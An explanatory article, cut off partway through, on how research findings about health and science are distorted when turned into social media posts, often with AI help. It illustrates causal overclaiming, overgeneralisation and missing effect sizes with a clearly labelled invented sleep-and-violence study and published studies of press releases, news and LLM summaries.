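# Factual distortion in AI-assisted social media posts about health and science research

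## How a study becomes a social media post

An AI-assisted post is a social media post that a large language model (LLM) wrote or edited, whether or not a person checked it. LLMs, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting it from patterns learned in training. People now use them to turn health and science research into short posts, which can mislead readers even when nothing in them is made up. A post may present a correlation as a cause, state findings with more certainty than the researchers did, leave out the size of the effect, name the wrong people, or hide differences between groups. Journalists and press officers made all of these mistakes long before chatbots existed. The mistakes matter more than usual in posts about research on mental illness and violence, because one imprecise sentence can make a large group of patients look dangerous.

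### From paper to post

A finding usually passes through several texts on its way to social media, each for a wider audience than the last. The researchers publish a paper of thousands of words, with their methods, tables and doubts about the result. They summarise it in an abstract of around 250 words. If a university or journal expects public interest, a press officer sends journalists a press release, and they write news stories from it, sometimes without reading the paper. The researcher, the university, a newspaper, a clinician or a member of the public who liked the headline then writes the post.

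Many people who write about a study work from the version just before theirs. If the press officer drops a "may", a reporter who reads only the release can't tell that the paper had one. People also skip the press release and news story by pasting an abstract into a chatbot and asking for a post, so no press officer or reporter has a chance to catch a mistake.

An LLM can enter the process at the start, when researchers write the paper. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated how often this happens from words that LLMs overuse. Going by the trend from 2018 to 2022, about 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 50% did. LLM help could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the 17-point excess implies that at least 17/67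 of abstracts, or about 25%, had such help. Using larger sets of overused words, the researchers reached 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. The method assumes that human vocabulary would have kept to its old trend, though some people have probably picked up chatbot words by now, and it doesn't distinguish light copy-editing from drafting. In passages of equal length, LLM help was about twice as common in the Discussion (68%) as in the Methods (32%). Authors interpret their results in the Discussion, where they need hedges such as "may" and "suggests" to mark uncertainty.

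Press offices have quickly adopted AI writing tools. CAIS's *AI Use in Science Communications Is Established, but Hardly Strategic* (2026) reports that, in a repeated survey of press office managers at German universities, 22% used text generators in 2023 and 84% in 2025, with 55% regularly using generative AI to produce text. Some offices use an LLM before anyone starts writing. AAMC's *Newsworthy Research* describes a customised ChatGPT at Emory University School of Medicine that summarises papers for communications staff, suggests story angles and identifies qualities that attract news media, such as novelty and human impact.

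Companies issue research news too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found that AI-modified text rose sharply on three corporate press release platforms from early 2023. Earlier readings of 2–3% were false alarms. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* also reports that the share of AI-modified text in United Nations releases rose from 3% in early 2023 to more than 13% by late 2024.

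Most universities post their releases on a distribution service instead of sending them to reporters one by one. One of the best known is EurekAlert!, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs. EurekAlert!'s *Content Eligibility Guidelines* bar AI-generated text, with case-by-case exceptions. They also make the contributing institution solely responsible for accuracy, and EurekAlert! staff do not review the science. It is hard to know how well institutions follow the ban. In the German survey, 69% of managers said their departments probably use generative AI more than they officially acknowledge.

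A press release seems to help a paper get news coverage. *Science newswire EurekAlert! quadruples academic papers' media coverage potential* (2025) is a press release about a Harvard study of 1,155 archaeology papers. Of the 224 papers with a release on EurekAlert!, 70% got coverage in at least one of 15 US news outlets, against 22% of the other 931. This difference doesn't establish that the releases caused the extra coverage, as "quadruples" implies, because press officers choose which papers to promote, and a paper with a good story would tend to get both a release and coverage. The first percentage is also only about three times the second. The "four times" may come from a statistical adjustment, but the release includes no explanation.

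LLMs also write some of the news stories. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classed about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of those articles by hand and found that 96.5% did not disclose any AI use.

A writer may not need to leave the app to draft a post with AI. LinkedIn offered AI writing tools inside its platform for years, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Developers have also built tools that turn a whole paper into social media content. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys these along with tools for making posters, slides and videos.

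### How many people read such posts, and how many an LLM wrote

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026. It found that 31% use social media for health information or advice at least once a month, and 29% use AI tools or chatbots, up from 17% in June 2024. The difference between the two channels is within the poll's 3-point margin of error. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use social media this way, at 40%. Among all adults who use social media for health information, 36% follow up with a doctor every time or most of the time.

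These figures count people who look for health information, but many more come across health posts while scrolling. In a July 2025 poll for KFF by the survey firm SSRS, 58% of adults said they had seen content about mental health on social media in the past month. Even people who said they never use social media for health information reported seeing some health content.

How much of this material an LLM wrote is harder to say. The best estimate so far comes from Pangram, the maker of the detector in the newspaper study. Its browser extension checks posts as a user scrolls past them, so it measures what people see, which may differ a lot from what exists. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the details. Users who agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 posts from five platforms, and Pangram counted each post once. It flagged 13.8% of them as AI-generated, and 25.7% of those over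 250 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* breaks the figures down by platform for April to June 2026:

| Platform | Fully AI-generated, 50–250 words | Fully AI-generated, over 250 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

The detector almost never mistakes human writing for AI writing, but it misses a lot of AI writing. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested a version of the same model on scientific abstracts. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. When LLMs rewrote abstracts, it classified 6.5% to 79.8% of the rewrites as human, depending on the LLM. It missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in any other field. These rates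 may not apply exactly to posts, but they suggest that the true shares of AI-written posts are higher than the table shows. The table also leaves out posts that mix human and AI writing, which made up another 22.9% of X's long articles.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are a lower bound for a different reason, because people who install an AI detector probably mute accounts that post AI text. This is plausible, but the volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that raise the average. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts and 62% of the flags, so a sample with fewer LinkedIn users would have had a much lower average than 13.8%. The rows for individual platforms are therefore safer to use than the total.

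Older work on Reddit found less AI text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined long comments from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those its detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-generated. AI text was marginal overall, with a monthly peak of 8.5% in a forum for teenagers, and it was rare in the forums on mental health and suicide. The strict threshold explains some of the gap from Pangram's figures, and the earlier dates probably explain more of it. On the wider web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. Pangram's social media figures are counts of flagged posts without that correction.

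The evidence has a bigger gap for health posts. KFF's poll question about social media gave Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as examples (KFF, 2026). Of these, Pangram covered only X. It also skipped posts under 50 words, which its model cannot classify reliably, so it excluded one-line summaries of studies.

### An invented study of sleep and assault

No one has run the following study. It is an invented example with round numbers.

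Researchers follow 2,000 outpatients with depression, aged 18 to 25, for a year. Half of them sleep poorly. At the end of the year, 60 of the 1,000 poor sleepers and 40 of the 1,000 others report having committed an assault.

| Group | Poor sleepers | Others | Relative risk | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 1.5 | 2 percentage points |
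| Men | 40 of 500 (8%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 2.0 | 4 percentage points |
| Women | 20 of 500 (4%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 1.0 | 0 |

This study is observational. The researchers recorded how people slept and what they did, but did not assign anyone to sleep well or badly. In a randomised trial, they might have given a randomly chosen half of the patients a treatment for insomnia and compared the two halves a year later. Random assignment tends to spread drinkers, people in violent homes and everyone else evenly between the halves, so a difference in assaults larger than chance would produce could be attributed to the treatment.

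Without that step, the two groups may differ in more than sleep. Heavy drinking disturbs sleep and also makes assault more likely. If more of the poor sleepers drink heavily, they could commit more assaults even if poor sleep had no effect on violence. A factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder. Researchers can adjust for a confounder such as drinking only if they have measured it.

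The table gives two effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. The relative risk is one group's risk divided by the other's. Here, 6% divided by 4% is 1.5, so the risk is 50% higher among poor sleepers. The absolute difference is one risk minus the other, which is 2 percentage points, or 20 more people in every 1,000. Of the 1,000 poor sleepers, 940 reported no assault. Both effect sizes describe the same result, but "50% higher" sounds far more alarming.

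A different sample of 2,000 patients would have given somewhat different counts. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty, and here it runs from about 1.02 to 2.22 for the relative risk. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The usual calculation works on the natural logarithm of the relative risk, which is 0.405. Its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary from sample to sample, is

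√(1/60 − 1/1000 + 1/40 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.199.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.405 gives 0.015 and 0.796, and converting back from logarithms gives 1.02 and 2.22. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference, and the lower end is only slightly above that. With 59 assaulters among the poor sleepers instead of 60, it would have fallen slightly below 1. So the data are consistent with a risk that is barely higher among poor sleepers or more than twice as high. The interval accounts only for chance, so it would be the same even if drinking explained the whole result.

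In the lower rows of the table, all of the extra assaults came from the men. The average of 1.5 doesn't show this difference between the sexes. Such variation is called heterogeneity when it is real, but here it may not be real, because the counts for each sex are small.

Now suppose that someone pastes the abstract into a chatbot, asks for something short and catchy, and posts the answer:

> Turns out bad sleep makes teenagers violent.

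The seven-word post has five errors. The writer uses "makes" to claim a cause that this observational study cannot establish. "Turns out" presents the result as settled, when the interval nearly includes no difference. The post gives no effect size, so readers cannot tell whether bad sleep goes with 2 more violent people in every 100 or with 50 more. "Teenagers" is the wrong label for a sample of outpatients with depression aged 18 to 25. The post also doesn't separate men from women, although poor sleep went with more assaults only among the men.

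## What counts as a distortion

A post distorts a study when it differs from the study in a way that would give an ordinary reader a wrong belief about what the researchers found. Every post differs from its study, but most differences are harmless. The invented study of sleep and assault helps show which ones are harmful.

Simplification changes the words but keeps the finding. If a writer replaces "reported having committed an assault" with "said they had attacked someone", the post becomes easier to read and stays accurate. An omission is harmless if the missing detail wouldn't change what a reader believes. Leaving out the standard error of 0.199, for example, would mislead few readers. But a post that doesn't mention that the participants had depression is a distortion, because readers will assume the result is about young people in general.

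Fabrication means adding something that has no basis in the study. "Poor sleepers were also arrested twice as often" would be a fabrication, because the researchers never looked at arrests. Readers can catch it by searching the paper for "arrested". Distortions are harder to catch, because each part of the post corresponds to something in the paper. "Bad sleep makes teenagers violent", for example, comes from a real table about sleep, young people and assault.

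The definition of distortion ignores intent, so it covers both deliberate disinformation and honest mistakes. A company that sells sleeping pills might post "bad sleep makes teenagers violent" even though it knows the study can't establish a cause. A busy press officer might get the same sentence from a chatbot and post it in good faith. Both posts count as distortions because they leave readers with the same wrong belief.

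### Three standards

A checker can compare a post with the wording of the source text, with what the study's evidence supports, or with what readers come to believe.

The source's wording is the easiest standard to check against. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* graded the main claim of each paper, press release and news story on seven levels. The lowest was no statement, "correlational" was in the middle, and the top two were "can cause" and "causal". The researchers took the claim from the title and first two sentences of a release or story, and from the abstract and discussion of a paper. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) also compared 4,900 LLM summaries with their source texts.

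Whether a text counts as distorted depends on which part of the source the checker compares it with. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) automatically rated the strength and certainty of 1.1 million pairs of findings. They found that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate findings from limitations sections. The same news story could therefore look cautious compared with the abstract and exaggerated compared with the limitations section.

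A bigger problem is that the paper itself may claim too much. The evidence standard therefore compares claims with what the study's design and data can support, rather than with what the paper says. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) applied this standard to 50 of the health studies that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and to 64 media articles about them. Two reviewers independently assessed how well each study could establish a cause and, separately, how strongly the paper and the media articles implied one. A third reviewer made the final ratings.

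The reviewers rated 70% of the studies low or very low on their ability to establish a cause. When the researchers compared these ratings with the reviewers' ratings of the causal language, the language was too strong for the evidence in 42% of the papers and 67% of the media articles (43 of 64). When asked directly, the reviewers judged the language too strong in fewer cases, 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles. In 55% of the media articles (35 of 64), the causal language was stronger than in the paper they covered. So at least 8 of the 64 overstated the evidence without using stronger causal language than the paper, and someone checking them only against the paper's wording would have missed the problem.

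Few researchers use the evidence standard on a large scale because it takes so much work. Haber and colleagues estimate that each reviewer spent three to six hours on a study. Even then, the two initial reviewers gave a study exactly the same rating for strength of evidence only 58% of the time.

The reader-belief standard concerns what people take away from a post, and a sentence can mislead them even if its author meant something accurate. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed one-sentence research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Some were generics, present-tense statements about a whole category without a quantity, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied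 to all people. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower. Both groups also found them less credible than laypeople did.

A psychologist may therefore write a generic that the public reads without the reservations colleagues would usually apply. Asking a chatbot how the sentence comes across may not help, because ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points broader. One weakness of the study is that its scale doesn't fully separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader thinks the result holds. A reader could recognise a sweeping claim without believing it.

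### A faithful post about a misleading paper

The standards can lead to opposite judgements of the same post. In 2001 a psychiatry journal published Study 329, a randomised trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in people aged 12 to 18. The paper described the drug as "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). In 2015 independent researchers reanalysed tens of thousands of pages of the original trial documents and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective in adolescents with depression.

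A post that reads "Randomised trial finds Paxil safe and effective for depressed teenagers" matches the wording of the 2001 paper. By the evidence standard, it is wrong about both safety and effectiveness, and a parent who believed it could make a dangerous decision. The post "This trial didn't show that Paxil works in teenagers" contradicts the paper but fits the data.

A chatbot given only the paper would have little chance of detecting the problem. The journal's first warning on the paper came on 30 September 2025, in an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to doubts about an article. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), other publications had cited the paper 451 times.

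Study 329 also shows why it helps to keep intent out of the definition. In 2012 the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. Retraction Watch reports that these included an allegation that the company helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article, the 2001 paper. Someone who shares the paper's conclusion today spreads the same wrong belief, even if they share it in good faith.

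A post that faithfully repeats the 2001 conclusion is therefore a distortion, because the definition compares a post with the study itself (what the researchers did and the data they collected), and the authors' account of the study may be wrong. The person who posts it may not have been careless. Error counts that use the source's wording as their standard miss such cases.

### How often people distorted findings before AI help was common

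*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides the best baseline for human writing. It compares about 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with reports of the same findings in science news or on Twitter (now X). The pairs come from a collection that Wright, Pei and colleagues published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so LLMs can have written few if any of the reports.

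The researchers kept only pairs whose content matched closely, then removed those that were almost word for word the same. Requiring a close match probably lowers the measured level of distortion because it excludes some of the worst reports, while removing near-copies probably raises it because it excludes many accurate ones.

They recruited online workers with at least an undergraduate degree in the field or a related one, and gave them four separate tasks:

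- For causality, raters labelled each finding as a causal claim, a correlation, an explicit statement of no relation, or no mention of a relation.
- For certainty, they rated each finding on a four-point scale from uncertain to certain.
- For generality, they saw the paper's finding and the report's together and chose the more general one, or called them equal.
- For sensationalism, they saw four findings at a time and picked the most and least sensational. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each finding.

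One pair shows how the ratings can move in different directions. The paper found that unhealthy weight control was more common among adolescents whose fathers talked to them about weight. The report's writer speculated that such talk from parents in general "could" lead to eating disorders in kids. The writer turned a correlation into a possible cause and widened the population, but also expressed less certainty than the researchers.

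The causal label changed in 54% of pairs and the certainty rating changed in 60%, including pairs in which the report was more cautious than the paper. The researchers also counted the changes most likely to mislead readers. The table shows these changes and the share of reports that were less general than the paper.

| Change from paper to report | Science news | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation or no relation became causation | 14.2% | 12.4% |
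| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| More sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Tweets were about as likely as news stories to strengthen a causal claim or raise certainty. They were much more likely to make a finding more general, and somewhat more likely to make it sensational. Among the four fields, psychology had the highest share of findings that became more general (58.8%) and the lowest share that became causal (10.9%).

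The raters often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The averages here were 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for both certainty and generality. If two raters would agree on 40% of findings by chance, a kappa of 0.2 means they agreed on 52%.

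For these three tasks, Wührl and colleagues collected three ratings of each item and combined them with a method that gives more weight to reliable raters. The combined labels should be better than one person's, but it isn't clear by how much. Labeling errors matter a lot for causality and certainty, because mislabeling either half of a pair can make it look as if something changed when it didn't.

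If 80% of the causal labels were right and the mistakes were random, a report that kept the paper's causal claim would get the same label as the paper only about 65% of the time. The other 35% of such reports would look like changes, and the observed 54% would correspond to a true share of a little over a third. The 80% is a guess, but the 54% and 60% figures are probably too high. The figures for causal strengthening are small enough that labelling mistakes could account for much of them. But they are shares of all pairs, including pairs where the paper already made a causal claim and the report could not strengthen it.

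The results for generality are more reliable because raters compared the two findings directly, making one judgement per pair instead of two. Random mistakes would also push the shares of "more general" and "less general" towards each other, yet among tweets "more general" was four times as common. The gap of 25 percentage points between tweets and news is also hard to explain by rater error, unless raters made different kinds of mistakes on tweets. It's reasonable to conclude that people usually made findings broader when they tweeted them, even if the exact 67.4% is uncertain.

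Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in how people read the sentences. If three graduates can't agree on whether a sentence contains a causal claim, people who see it in a feed will probably read it in different ways too.

Wührl and colleagues also tested whether software could find these changes. They trained small language models on the human labels and gave three general-purpose LLMs the same instructions and examples as the raters. They scored the first three tasks with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

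| Task | Best trained model | Best prompted LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causality (F1) | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Certainty (F1) | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Generality (F1) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Sensationalism (correlation with human scores) | 0.61 | 0.57 |

These scores are all too low for checking a single post reliably. Even a model that judged every finding correctly would lose points wherever the human labels were wrong. The prompted LLMs were LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current chatbot would do.

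The researchers then ran their best models on 35,150 pairs from news and 72,032 from Twitter. The models rated the vast majority of tweets as more certain than the paper, and found more causal changes in tweets than in news. The human raters had found almost no difference between tweets and news on either measure. When checked against new human labels for 108 findings, the models had F1 scores of 0.65 for causality and 0.59 for certainty, so many of their ratings may be wrong. The clipped style of tweets may also have affected the models' ratings. The smaller set of human ratings is therefore the safer baseline.

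### Does an error depend on what the summary is for?

In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, a summary overgeneralises if it broadens a claim beyond the source text. Changing "participants reported lower anxiety after the intervention" to "the intervention reduces anxiety" therefore counts as an error, whether or not the intervention reduces anxiety. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to the study on the grounds that a broader claim isn't necessarily a worse one.

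Grawitch points out that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. Researchers routinely go much further in the Discussion, and other scientists expect them to. People read a summary to learn what a study means, so some generalising is necessary. On this view, comparing a summary with the abstract measures how closely it follows that text, but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

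Like Study 329, this is a good argument against treating source wording as the final test, but it doesn't show that broad summaries are harmless. Researchers who generalise in a Discussion have described their participants and outcome measures a few pages earlier, so a reader who doubts the inference can check it. Someone scrolling past a post usually sees only the post. If it reads "poor sleep linked to assault in young people", they would have no reason to guess that every participant was being treated for depression.

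The experiment by Peters and colleagues supports this reply. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, perhaps because their training taught them how limited a single study tends to be. When the same conclusions were put in the past tense, psychologists narrowed their reading much more than laypeople did. The readers who most need a cue such as "reduced" instead of "reduces" may therefore miss it.

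A post can't include every limit in the paper. It needs only those that would change what its readers believe, which depends partly on who they are. In a newsletter for sleep researchers who will open the paper anyway, "poor sleep linked to assault in young people" might not mislead anyone. On a public feed, the writer should add "with depression".

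## Causal claims the study cannot support

A causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed something. "Bad sleep makes teenagers violent" implies that some assaults would not have happened if the same people had slept well. The invented study found only a correlation, with assaults more common among poor sleepers. A writer can turn a correlation into a causal claim by changing one verb, so researchers who study this error grade claims by their wording.

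### How strong is each verb?

Four levels cover most claims:

| Level | Typical wording | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No relation | "not associated with", "no difference" | Sleep was not associated with assault. |
| Correlation | "associated with", "correlated with", "more likely" | Poor sleepers were more likely to report an assault. |
| Conditional cause | "may", "might" or "appears to" before a causal verb | Poor sleep may increase the risk of assault. |
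| Cause | "increases", "reduces", "makes", "leads to", "contributes to" | Poor sleep increases the risk of assault. |

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) used the seven-level scale from the previous section. The scale ranks "can increase" just below "increases" and puts "linked to" at a separate level, "ambiguous", between correlation and conditional cause.

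Researchers disagree about whether some words are causal. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), which used software to grade the conclusions of abstracts, counts "can increase" as a full causal claim. That seems right for the sleep study, because "Poor sleep can lead to assault" means that it sometimes does, and the study didn't show even that. The same paper treats "linked with" as correlational, and *Watch your language*, a study of 200 veterinary papers, lists "linked to" as non-causal.

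"Predicts" is harder to classify because it has a technical meaning. Both papers treat "predictor" as non-causal, since a predictor only has to improve a guess, as a falling barometer does for rain. In the sleep study, 100 of the 2,000 patients reported an assault, so the best guess for a patient we know nothing else about is a 5% chance. Learning that the patient sleeps poorly raises it to 6%. "Poor sleep predicts violence" is technically correct, but many readers would probably expect a much bigger increase.

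"Boosts" means "increases", so it is a causal verb, as are "cuts", "fuels" and "triggers". *Watch your language* lists "protective factor" as non-causal, but the phrase looks causal too. A reader who hears that good sleep is a protective factor could reasonably decide to sleep more for protection.

People also make causal claims without the usual verbs. In *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations*, Shi and Morstatter (2026) used a trained classifier to find causal language in 16.8 million Reddit titles. Their examples include "Every concealer I try gives me pimples" and "Terrible forearm/elbow pain from pull ups". Searching a chatbot's draft for "causes" would miss both.

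Advice can also imply a cause. "Want to stay out of trouble? Get more sleep" makes sense only if sleep affects behaviour. Researchers often give such advice. *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) cites a review of health papers in which 60.3% of discussion sections recommended an action, about twice the share of abstracts that did.

### Confounding and reverse causation

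Heavy drinking, the confounder from the invented study, could explain the whole result. Suppose that 10% of heavy drinkers and 2% of everyone else commit an assault during the year, however well they sleep. Suppose also that half of the poor sleepers drink heavily, compared with a quarter of other people.

| Group | Poor sleepers | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy drinkers | 50 of 500 (10%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |
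| Everyone else | 10 of 500 (2%) | 15 of 750 (2%) |
| Total | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

The totals match those of the original study, with a relative risk of 1.5. But among heavy drinkers, poor sleepers have the same risk as others, and this is also true among people who don't drink heavily. If the researchers had measured drinking and made the comparison within each of these two groups, the relative risk would have fallen to 1.0. Treating these patients' insomnia would prevent no assaults unless it also changed how much they drank. Drinking could also explain why only the men's figures differed, if 75% of male poor sleepers and 25% of each other group drank heavily.

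In reverse causation, the supposed outcome comes first. Suppose the researchers asked about both sleep and assault at the end of the year. Someone who attacked a relative in March might be lying awake because of the court case. "Violence ruins young people's sleep" would then fit the data as well as the original post does. Recording sleep at the start of the year would rule out this explanation for later assaults. But a history of violence could still have disturbed a patient's sleep before the study and made another assault more likely.

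### When observational data can support a causal claim

A randomised trial is the most direct way to deal with these problems, but not the only one. Researchers know that smoking causes lung cancer, without having randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years, because many observational studies with different weaknesses agreed. Risk rose with the number of cigarettes and fell after people quit, and no plausible confounder was strong enough to explain the pattern. *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* notes that such studies are a crucial source of evidence when a trial would be infeasible or unethical. This is the case for much research on violence.

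The design of a single observational study can also rule out some alternative explanations. Some studies found more autism among children whose mothers took Tylenol, a US brand of paracetamol, during pregnancy. But people take Tylenol for fever and infection, which are possible confounders. Scientific American's *Does Tylenol Use during Pregnancy Cause Autism?* cites a study of more than two million people in which children of women hospitalised with an infection during pregnancy were about 30% more likely to develop autism. Swedish researchers compared siblings, one exposed to Tylenol before birth and the other not. Siblings share a family environment and much of their genetics, so those factors could explain much less of any difference between them. According to Your Local Epidemiologist, a public health newsletter, the researchers found the association across the whole population, but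 it disappeared when they compared siblings.

Researchers can also use an arbitrary cut-off. If a clinic offers insomnia treatment to patients who score 15 or more on a sleep questionnaire, patients who score 14 should be nearly the same as those who score 15 in drinking, history and other respects. A sudden drop in assaults at a score of 15 would suggest that the treatment reduced them. This design, called regression discontinuity, depends on assumptions that readers can check, such as that staff didn't change the scores of patients they were worried about.

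Large observational studies have misled doctors. The long-running US Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after menopause to fewer cardiovascular problems. Randomised trials later showed the opposite, apart from benefits in younger women, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals.

Some researchers think authors should use more causal language. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* gives the example of a study of wine and heart disease. If the researchers wanted to know only whether the two go together, they would have no reason to adjust for confounders. Adjusting for them suggests they want to know whether wine affects the heart, and it would be more honest to say so. This is a good argument for stating the question openly, but asking a causal question doesn't guarantee that the study can answer it. A post can state both the question and the study's limits: "Researchers wanted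 to know whether poor sleep leads to assault, but this study can't show whether it does."

Even careful authors can imply causation that their study can't establish. Shi and Morstatter compared Reddit posts that had causal titles with similar posts that didn't, and found deeper comment threads under the causal ones. In their abstract, they describe causal language as "consistently associated with" deeper conversations, but in their title they use the verb "shapes". Matching accounts only for the differences they measured, so the abstract's wording is safer to copy.

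Overly cautious wording can also mislead readers. "Smoking is linked to lung cancer", for example, suggests doubt that no longer exists. A causal verb in a post needs support from the study's design or from the wider evidence, and the writer should know which of the two supports it.

### Overclaiming in press releases, news and papers

Sumner and colleagues showed that the press releases journalists receive often already contain the causal claim. They examined 462 press releases about health research, of which 182 were relevant to their analysis of causal claims from correlational studies. They counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim was stronger than the paper's. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* gives the exaggeration rate as 33%, with a confidence interval of 26% to 40%. This is probably the rate among the 182 releases on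 correlational research, because the interval is about the right width for 182 releases and too wide for 462.

In the original study, news stories tended to make strong claims when the press releases did. A later replication with almost the same title, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found similar levels of exaggeration and a similarly strong association. Neither study found that exaggerated releases got more news coverage. The replication cites a German study in which 45% of news headlines made a stronger causal claim than the paper they covered.

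Exaggeration in press releases is correlated with exaggeration in news, but this does not show that one causes the other. People may be prone to exaggerate certain findings, in which case journalists would have overstated them even if the press releases had not.

Haber, Breskin and colleagues started with what people shared instead of what press offices sent out. In *There is a large disparity between what people see in social media* (2018), reviewers judged the language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the most-shared health papers of 2015 and 48% of the media articles about them. Only 6% of the studies provided strong evidence of a cause, but 20% of the papers and 44% of the media articles used language that strongly implied one. The researchers also found that 58% of the media articles had at least one major error about the study's question, results, population or intervention.

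This later account, a blog post, describes the 48% differently, as the share of media articles that used stronger language than the study they covered. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because an article can repeat a paper's overclaim without adding to it. The sample also reflects what people shared, which may differ from typical health news. The 50 studies accounted for more than half of all social media shares of health research that year, and bold claims may have helped some of them spread.

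Many abstracts already contain causal claims, so journalists and press officers are not solely to blame. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* found causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions. The *Position* paper cites two earlier counts with almost the same result: 31% of observational papers from four obesity and nutrition journals in 2006, and about 32% of some 38,000 observational studies in a medical database. The two larger counts measured only wording, so some of the claims may have been justified.

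Isch, Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania avoided most of that problem. In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* (August 2026), they examined 194,631 social science articles that appeared to rely only on cross-sectional data, in which researchers measure everything at one time. Such data usually can't show which of two things came first, so reverse causation is hard to exclude. The researchers left out designs such as regression discontinuity. Silicon Canals gives the figures:

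- 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract.
- The share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000, then rose to more than 60% by 2024.
- In 2024 it was 84% in business research, 67% in economics, 55% in psychology, 53% in political science and 46% in sociology.
- It was higher in journals above the median rank (54.4%) than in those below it (43.3%).

A language model trained on GPT-4o's labels did the coding. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those of experts, they found that it missed some causal claims but seldom labeled other claims as causal, so the true share may be slightly higher than 46.3%. But two of the researchers also read a sample of papers from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the rest may have had better grounds for a causal claim. The rise since 2000 is too large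 to dismiss, though a changing mix of fields and journals could account for part of it.

How common the problem looks also depends on whether one counts articles or individual claims. Of the articles with full text available, 81.8% had at least one causal passage, but a long paper has many places where one could appear. When the researchers matched individual claims in 100 papers to their abstracts, only 26.8% of the claims were overstated. The 46.3% figure is probably more relevant to AI-assisted posts, because people usually paste the abstract into a chatbot.

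### What LLMs do with a correlation

An LLM could turn a correlation into a cause because it can't work out what the data show, or because it leaves out a warning it could have given. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested the first possibility with a task from psychology. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients. Each line recorded whether a patient had the treatment and whether they recovered, and every list had the same recovery rate with and without it. Psychologists call the difference between the two rates the contingency:

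contingency = P(recovery with treatment) − P(recovery without treatment)

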